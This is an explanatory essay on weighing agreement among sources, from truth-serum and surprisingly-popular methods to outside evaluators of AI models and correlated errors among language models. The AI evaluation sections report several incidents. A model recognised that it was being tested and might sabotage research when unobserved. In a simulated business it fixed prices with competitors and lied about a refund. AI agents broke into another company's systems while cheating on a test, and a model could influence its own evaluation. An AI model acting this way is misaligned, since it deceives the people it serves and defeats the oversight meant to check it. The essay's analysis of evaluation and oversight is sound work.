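Weighting by performance did best in both cases. For office rents it gave all the weight to one of the five investment managers. But there were only two cases, and the same test questions were used to set the weights and measure the result, which favours the method. The formula that modelled dependence did badly on the first panel because its ranges were far too narrow. So even when we know that sources share errors, we may not have a good way to correct for them.

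The method also does not address motives, since the contractor could answer every test question honestly and still lie about the town's water. The official can partly solve this by hiding the test. If the contractor's analysis is quick, the official could hand over three bottles of clean water labelled as if they came from the supply. A contractor who always reports contamination would report it in all three, but one with a 20% false alarm rate would do so less than 1% of the time. Distinguishing a 20% false alarm rate from a 10% one would take dozens of bottles.

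### Asking each source what the others will say

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Everyone says what they believe and predicts how the others will answer. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) explains that people score well if their predictions are accurate and if the answer they give is more common than the group predicted. For example, if half the group gives an answer, those who gave it earn a high score if people had expected it from only a quarter of the group, and a low score if they had expected it from three quarters.

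This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who tastes chlorine in the water will expect more of their neighbours to taste it than someone who doesn't. The neighbours who taste nothing lower the average prediction, so someone who tastes it should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly therefore gives them the best expected score, provided the others are honest too.

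The Bayesian truth serum needs a large group because it compares people's predictions with how often each answer was given. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this requirement a major drawback. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that Prelec identified two conditions that weaken the serum. If everyone already knows how common each opinion is, their own opinion no longer affects their predictions. The reward for honesty also shrinks if people give the same answer for different reasons. For sources with a stake in the decision, the reward would also have to be worth more than getting the decision they want.

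Asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer can help find the right answer when most people are wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

Suppose we ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 60 say yes, and they expect 90% of the group to agree. The other 40 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people think it is Philadelphia, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, the group predicts that 82% will say yes and 18% will say no. Since 40% actually say no, the correct answer is "surprisingly popular", meaning more popular than the group predicted.

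MIT News reports that the method made 21% fewer errors than majority votes on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. It made 24% fewer than votes weighted by people's confidence. According to Nature Asia, the experiments used groups of 20 to 50 people.

The answers to those questions already existed, so some people could know them. Forecasting is a harder test because there may be no informed minority to find. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) noted that few people had applied the method to future events, and tested it on football, basketball and the 2018 US midterm elections. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) tested it on 256 American football games, but Lee and colleagues later corrected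 a coding error that affected the results for self-rated experts.

A related approach uses people's predictions of each other's forecasts to pick out experts who have no track record. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) found that it clearly outperformed existing methods on 500 yes-or-no problems. However, according to *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024), nobody yet fully understands when the surprisingly popular method finds the truth or how many people it needs.

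The method can't help the official decide whether three agreeing sources are right. Since all three say the water is contaminated, that answer will be surprisingly popular unless every source predicted complete agreement.

But the second question is still worth asking. A source that tested the water independently, and shares the official's view of the error rates, should put the chance that another source will also report contamination at 38%. Even a source that is certain of its own result should say only 80%, because other sources miss one contamination in five. If the contractor says that the campaign group will definitely report it, the contractor probably knows something about where the group got its information. Asking the question would not reveal a hidden failure, such as a faulty batch of test kits. A dishonest source could also guess the question's purpose, so the official should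 ask it early and casually.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence agencies have had a standard way to record such judgments since the Second World War. The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed and NATO still uses, gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability can't be judged. The numbers run from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"), with 6 for information whose truth can't be judged. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

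Grading sources and information separately is useful because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. But information gets the top grade, 1, only if other sources confirm it. Each of the official's three reports could get a 1 because the other two agree with it, even if all three came from one engineer. An official who then treated the three 1s as three pieces of evidence would count the same agreement twice.

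*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) raised a similar worry about sources that confirm each other's highly improbable story. Samet also tested how 37 US Army captains finishing an intelligence course understood the code. The rules told them to treat the reliability and accuracy scales as independent, but only about a quarter did. The rest assumed that a reliable source's information would also get a good accuracy grade. When the captains turned the grades into probabilities, each was fairly consistent, but they differed widely from one another. So an analyst who writes "probably true" may mean something quite different from what the reader understands.

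Samet describes an earlier study of an army field exercise in which 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone made up 74%. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the official solution on 49% of their ratings of information, and giving them a flow chart did not help.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 people from the general public. Participants saw only the codes, without any report. For each code, they rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They made most of these ratings twice so the researchers could check their consistency.

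The source's grade and the information's grade both affected every rating, in most cases about equally, but trustworthiness ratings depended more on the source, even though the question was about the information. Of the two most mismatched codes, analysts rated improbable information from a completely reliable source (A5) as less accurate than confirmed information from an unreliable source (E1). The general public's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. In both groups, people who thought information was more accurate were more willing to use it.

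Kelly and colleagues found that analysts gave their most consistent ratings when the two grades differed moderately, as in A3, and their least consistent when the grades matched at the top or bottom of the scales. The public were also most consistent with moderate differences, but only the contrast with the most mismatched codes was significant. An earlier study had suggested that analysts judge matching codes more consistently than mismatched ones, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers reanalysed its data with their new scoring rule. They still consider the question open because the answer depends on how consistency is scored.

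Training made little visible difference, as the analysts' results broadly resembled the public's. Only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales. The experiments tested how people read the codes, so they cannot show whether reports graded A1 are true more often than reports graded C3.

Samet recommended replacing both grades with one number for how likely the report is to be true. That would remove the ambiguity in the wording, but it would hide how much of the confidence comes from the source, other reports and the analyst's prior beliefs. Anyone combining several reports needs that breakdown to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Kelly and colleagues suggest testing a different scheme by Icard, which records whether a source is honest, imprecise or dishonest, and whether the content is true, indeterminate or false. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*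 (2024) develops a formal method for sorting messages into descriptive categories of this kind. Such categories would help the official decide whether to use a second test kit because the contractor is imprecise or a different contractor because the first is dishonest.

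## How much is agreement among outside experts worth in decisions about AI?

An AI company about to release a new model has a problem much like the official's. It must decide by a launch date whether the model is safe enough, and its own tests may not settle the question. Governments are in an even weaker position, because the company has the model and the test results and employs most of the people who understand them. Companies and governments therefore both turn to outside experts.

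Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a company's argument that its model is safe. Auditors check whether the company's safety controls work as it claims, and forecasters estimate how fast AI will improve and how much harm it might do.

The AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its abilities and risks, describes how the company decided to release it. Internal teams tested the model, another internal team criticised their findings, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy made the decision. The outside testers included two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart CAISI, and two private organisations, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates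 advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports after the release.

### The position in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US government's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of controls and audits. Companies are to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have their boards review the results.

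The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline before its auditor has checked anything.

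Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let evaluators work inside their companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

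In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

### What can outsiders check?

Evaluators have usually had much less access than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limits on their access to the model, the information they get about it and the time they have.

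Many evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers. Testing this way has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Evaluators with "white-box" access can also inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Companies worry that white-box access could help someone steal the model or copy its design.

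Evaluators also depend on the company to tell them how it trained and tested the model, and they often cannot verify what it says. In one case OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance is another unverified report from an interested source.

Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, they write, evaluators can usually find obvious problems but cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a long test, the company may change the model and release a version that nobody outside has examined.

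miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected testing periods from public documents, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. Some recent examples are:

| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
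| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms the three working days. Companies published no testing period for many other models, so the table may not be typical.

Shortening a test mainly makes it less reassuring when testers find nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that testers never raise false alarms. If a month of testing would catch 80% of dangerous models, finding nothing lowers the probability of danger to about 2%. If three days of testing would catch only 30%, finding nothing lowers it to about 7%. If testers do find a dangerous ability in three days, that finding is as reliable as one from a month of testing.

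### When an evaluator declines to give a view

Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the release. In preliminary tests it found no serious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without new experiments, which would take significant time, and it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint summary that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model.

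Apollo in effect gave its own result a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone counting the organisations that tested the model and found nothing seriously wrong might still include Apollo by mistake.

The UK institute found no case in which the model sabotaged AI safety research, and Anthropic wrote that the institute's findings largely matched its own. But the institute warned that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. When asked, the model recognised a single test conversation as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5.

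Andon Labs was the most critical, although it had set out to measure ability rather than safety. In its simulated vending-machine business, the model agreed on prices with competitors and lied to a customer about a refund. Unlike in the other tests, the model could gain from behaving badly.

### METR's review of the automated-research argument

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was that the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had passed most of Anthropic's automated tests for this ability, so the company based this judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

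METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is unusually open about what the reviewers saw. Anthropic gave them its internal review, some results from monitoring whether its research was speeding up, the survey questions, and details of how it had followed up on the answers. They also had material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and passages it had removed from a public report. METR added its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete.

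METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to show it. Its main criticisms were of the survey, which asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability they could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen this answer, and their agreement would have looked reassuring even though each saw a substantial risk.

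Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted these five, but not those who had answered "unlikely", and later reported that none of the 16 thought the model had reached the threshold. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. A follow-up like this can correct people who overestimated the model but not people who underestimated it, so it tends to produce agreement on the answer that suits the company. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and wording that Anthropic meant to use it to rule the risk in or out.

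METR also made a more basic objection, that AI could speed up research enormously without fully replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the general direction. Showing that a model cannot do the whole job therefore does not rule out the danger. METR also wanted a better argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, and said it lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate this properly.

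#### Two versions of the same review

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review of the risk report on 27 April 2026. The original assessed the report as it stood, and the updated version allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

One of the five employees never directly answered the question about the threshold, and Anthropic counted this missing answer as a "no". The original review describes this as a significant issue. It also lists a minor issue, which is that the survey referred to "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but the risk report left out the word "modest". The updated review drops both points and contains no criticism of how Anthropic presented its evidence. The conclusion and the other criticisms are unchanged. METR recommends that readers use the original.

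#### Where METR's agreement came from

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

This makes METR's agreement more valuable in one way, since METR was not simply repeating Anthropic's reasoning. But nobody could have had the evidence from public use when Anthropic decided to release the model, so a person deciding in early February with only Anthropic's argument would probably not have had METR's agreement. METR's review of a separate report on sabotage, from March 2026, also relied partly on public use. METR would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major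 incident.

### Who controls what reviewers publish?

While METR was reviewing the automated-research argument, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's findings, but it did not use the veto or remove anything. METR was free throughout to tell people that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use quietly.

The terms were better for a wider assessment that METR carried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, and had no right to approve the public report. But each company could withdraw without any announcement, and could have its private information removed or anonymized. METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with the companies. It rarely objected to redactions, and it left out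 some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

A veto and a wish to stay on good terms affect the evidence differently. Suppose reviewers examine 100 companies, 20 of which have a serious safety problem. Like the official's sources, the reviewers report a problem at 80% of the companies that have one and 20% of those that don't. They would write 68 favourable reviews, 64 of them correct, and 32 critical ones.

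If every criticised company used a veto, the public would see 68 favourable reviews and no critical ones. Each favourable review would still be 94% likely to be right, because vetoes remove only critical reviews. But the unanimity would be misleading about the industry, because half of the 32 companies with no published review would have a serious problem.

Now suppose there is no veto, but reviewers turn half of their critical findings into favourable ones to protect their access. There would be 84 favourable reviews, and 86% of them would be right, hardly better than the 80% a reader would have assumed without any review. METR describes much milder pressure, but pressure of this kind weakens even a single favourable review.

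Anthropic now has three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, which studies biological risks, need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.

### What would agreement between reviewers show?

Suppose three outside organisations all conclude that a model is safe. They may have a lot in common, even if they are separate and their staff are honest.

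| What they share | How it could mislead them all |
|---|---|
| The model version | The danger arises in a version that none of them tested |
| Company documents | A mistake or omission by the company affects every review |
| Methods | The model recognises this kind of test and behaves well |
| Funding | Criticism could cost them income |
| Hope of future access | Each has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt |

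The first row describes a practical concern. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Having ten evaluators test that version instead of one would not have helped.

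Every evaluator could miss a dangerous model that recognises tests. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that each evaluator would normally catch 80% of dangerous models without false alarms, but that 30% of dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well in all of them. If one evaluator finds nothing, the probability of danger falls to 4.7%. If three find nothing, it falls to 3.3%, and adding more evaluators cannot lower it below 3.2%. If no dangerous models recognised the tests, three evaluators finding nothing would lower it to less than 0.1%.

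Outside experts can also agree because they all rely on results produced with the company's own tools. Anthropic says its staff, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the systems that tested the model and to analyse the results. It recognises that a model with harmful aims could influence its own evaluation this way, but did not think this was a significant risk with this model. Reviewers who relied on the company's results would inherit any errors the model had introduced.

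Some reviewers may also share a background. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. If those ties bias evaluators, it should be toward raising the alarm. Their agreement that a model is dangerous would then be weaker evidence, and their agreement that it is safe would be stronger.

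The formula for the effective number of sources is little help here because nobody can measure how correlated reviewers' errors are when the catastrophe they are judging has never happened.

### Do the reviewers' interests oppose the company's?

An AI company gains from releasing a model on time and from looking responsible. An outside evaluator risks its reputation if it approves a model that later does serious harm, and it may gain attention by finding a danger the company missed. Evaluators therefore have some reason to disagree with the company, whereas the official's three sources had no such reason to disagree with each other.

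The strength of this reason depends on who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside an AI company should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money.

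The company also chooses its reviewers, so even well-paid and honest ones may not be typical. If it knows which reviewers are easier to satisfy, it can get agreement by choosing them, without influencing anyone, much as the campaign group could by forwarding only its positive tests.

Evaluators inside a company also need its employees to speak freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less.

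### Why consult them anyway?

Without outside reviewers, the only assessment would come from the organisation with the most to gain from a favourable one. A review can be useful even if it barely changes the estimated probability of danger. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and told it how to improve future surveys. These improvements are useful whether or not METR was right that the risk was very low.

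METR's criticisms also make its agreement more believable. A reviewer who approved every report would be like the follower who repeats everything the guru believes. METR rejected much of the argument and stated what it would have concluded without other evidence, which shows that it was prepared to disagree.

Reviewers are most useful when they look at different things. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes such a division of work at OpenAI. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. This division makes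 the four groups less likely to make the same mistake. But each group is answering a different question, so four favourable results should not be counted as four separate confirmations that a model is safe.

Charnock and colleagues write that outside review risks leaks, requires company staff to spend time supervising evaluators, and can delay releases. They think companies can limit most of these problems by borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. A government that cannot wait for a full review could at least ask which version each evaluator tested and for how long, what the company told them, who paid, and whether the company could have stopped them from publishing.

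### How accurate have forecasters been?

Forecasters don't need a company's permission, and time eventually shows whether many of their predictions were right. The largest test so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, held from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes how the 169 participants made predictions, discussed them in teams, and tried to persuade each other. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 experts, some of them in AI.

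The institute's 2025 paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compared the predictions with what happened. Three of the questions were about how well the best AI models would do by mid-2025 on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). Another was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to each actual outcome.

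| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on every question. A government that consulted them in 2022 would have heard two respected groups with different training agree that AI was unlikely to improve as fast as it did. They may have made the same error because they were looking at the same record of past progress.

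The experts did better than the superforecasters. On each of the four questions, they gave what actually happened between 2 and 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, these ratios come to about 65, but multiplying them assumes that the questions were independent, and all four results probably reflect the same surprise, that AI in general improved quickly. The ratio on a single question is therefore a fairer measure of how much more the experts deserve to be trusted.

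The two groups disagreed more about the long term. The median AI expert in the tournament gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so short-term accuracy gives little reason to side with either group.

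In 2025 the institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks several hundred experts in computing, industry, economics and policy the same kinds of question, so errors should come to light sooner. The experts disagree widely, and an average of their answers hides this.

Another of its studies, published in 2025, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but a model that OpenAI released in April 2025 had already reached that level when researchers tested it. Most of the panel had therefore been proved wrong about the timing by the time the study came out. The experts'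 estimate of how much the risk would rise may still be right, but there is no quick way to check it.

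## Does agreement among AI models count as confirmation?

An outside review like METR's takes weeks. An official with two days left could give five AI models the three reports on the water supply, ask each how likely contamination is, and have the answers in minutes at almost no cost. AI developers already do something similar on a large scale when they use models as "judges" of other models' answers, often keeping a verdict only if several judges agree.

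Five models that agree may all be making the same mistake. Companies train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, and models from one family share a design. These shared errors are fairly easy to measure, unlike those of human reviewers, because researchers can ask models thousands of questions with known answers.

### Asking one model many times

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers reduces only the random part of the error.

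Combining answers can remove very little of the error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small, publicly downloadable models 529 questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. Each model answered each question about 350 times. Combining thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. A model that greatly underestimated a quantity usually did so in every run.

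A model's consistency is weak evidence that it is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 runs per question of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced. On most graduate-level science questions, it gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, but 48% of these answers were wrong. Still, in every test and for every model in the study, the answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right.

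Repetition helped more in one forecasting test. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had a search tool, lowered the average squared error of its probabilities by 6.6%.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

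Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, matched more often. Pairs of more accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. Shared errors also distort grading, because when one model judges another, it marks any mistake they share as correct. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves.

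These models, like the three in the next study, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced most of them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

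The formula for the effective number of sources makes three such models equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. If the errors of the official's three sources were this closely related, their agreement would raise the probability of contamination to roughly 36%, compared with 31% for one report and 88% for three independent ones.

However, some of this correlation comes from the events rather than the models. When something unlikely happens, everyone who called it unlikely errs in the same direction. Suppose half of all events happen, and two unconnected forecasters assign an average probability of 60% to events that happen and 40% to those that don't. If each one's forecasts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.8. The figure of 1.2 correctly describes how little averaging the three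 models improves a forecast, but their agreement may be better evidence than that figure suggests. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those correlations come from earlier research, not the same 568 questions.

Studies that count right and wrong answers avoid this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges. Each model picked the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If they had erred independently, a majority of the three would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93% of the time.

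Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of that correlation, because accurate judges all appear wrong when the key is wrong. If 3% of the key were wrong, three otherwise independent judges with these scores would show a correlation of about 0.3. But the correlation was 0.60 on a second set of 300 pairs, where the same judges were right only 71% of the time and a few mistakes in the key would matter much less.

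| Sources | Task | Error correlation | Equivalent independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one small model | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 answers from different small models | Rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Judging answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small models, each with two prompts | Judging answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |

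### Dependence or a tempting wrong answer?

Unconnected models may give the same wrong answer because it is plausible, just as people may wrongly name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. Kim and colleagues compared models with random guessing, which makes any agreement on a plausible mistake look like evidence of a connection.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead compared each pair of models with all the others. They had 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, answer every question in ten tests five times. For each of the 703 pairs, they calculated how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models matched on the same questions.

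Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9% of questions and at least one will be wrong on 51%. If wrong answers from the other models match 60% of the time, this pair should share a wrong answer on 5.4% of questions, which is about 11% of those where at least one is wrong. If they actually give the same wrong answer in 25% of those cases, the excess is 14 percentage points out of a possible 89, which gives a score of 0.16.

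Real pairs of models had scores of this size, averaging 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most similar and 0.09 for those whose writing was least similar. Tieman and Markou measured similarity by how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' answers to open-ended prompts together, after allowing for which characters the answers used.

So tempting answers do not explain all of the agreement. But the calculation assumes that two models' errors fall on unrelated questions, so some of the excess could come from questions that are hard for every model. It also leaves out mistakes that nearly all the models make, even if they learned them from the same web pages. Those mistakes are the most worrying for a decision-maker because asking another model would not reveal them.

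### Majority votes

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of them, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model gave. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

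Someone who had to choose one of the 15 models blindly would usually have done better with the majority vote, which beat 11 of them. The average model was right on only 75% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

The problem is partly that weak models outvote strong ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. On a hard test, a group's vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament about business ventures in which combining the top three models or all 20 also gave worse results than the best model alone.

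Voting cannot find an answer that none of the models gives. Chen had 67 models, including GPT-5.5, attempt 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. The formula for the effective number of sources also relies on pairwise correlations, so it can miss a hidden failure that affects every model. However, a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, and 17 problems is a small number.

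Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all the models share, because with enough models, one will probably pick the right option by luck. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered correctly. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that no model answered correctly.

### Models that read the same evidence

If the official gives the same three reports to five models, their answers are five readings of evidence the official already had. A model may usefully point out that all three reports mention the same sample, but none of the models has tested the water. Models that search the web could add independent evidence, unless they all find the same article.

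The danger is greater if somebody has arranged the evidence to mislead. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using AI agents that read a shared feed of true posts arranged in this way. The agents still accepted more than half of the unsupported rumours after a majority vote or a review of the same posts.

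Letting models discuss their answers can make the answers look more reliable than they are. In the study of rough estimates, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error its members shared. As with human sources, it is better to collect each model's answer before it sees the others.

### When does combining models help?

Combining models works best when they are about equally good and make different mistakes. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best of them, and the mixed group was right about 2.7 percentage points more often. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similar models reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, although no mixture beat the most accurate model.

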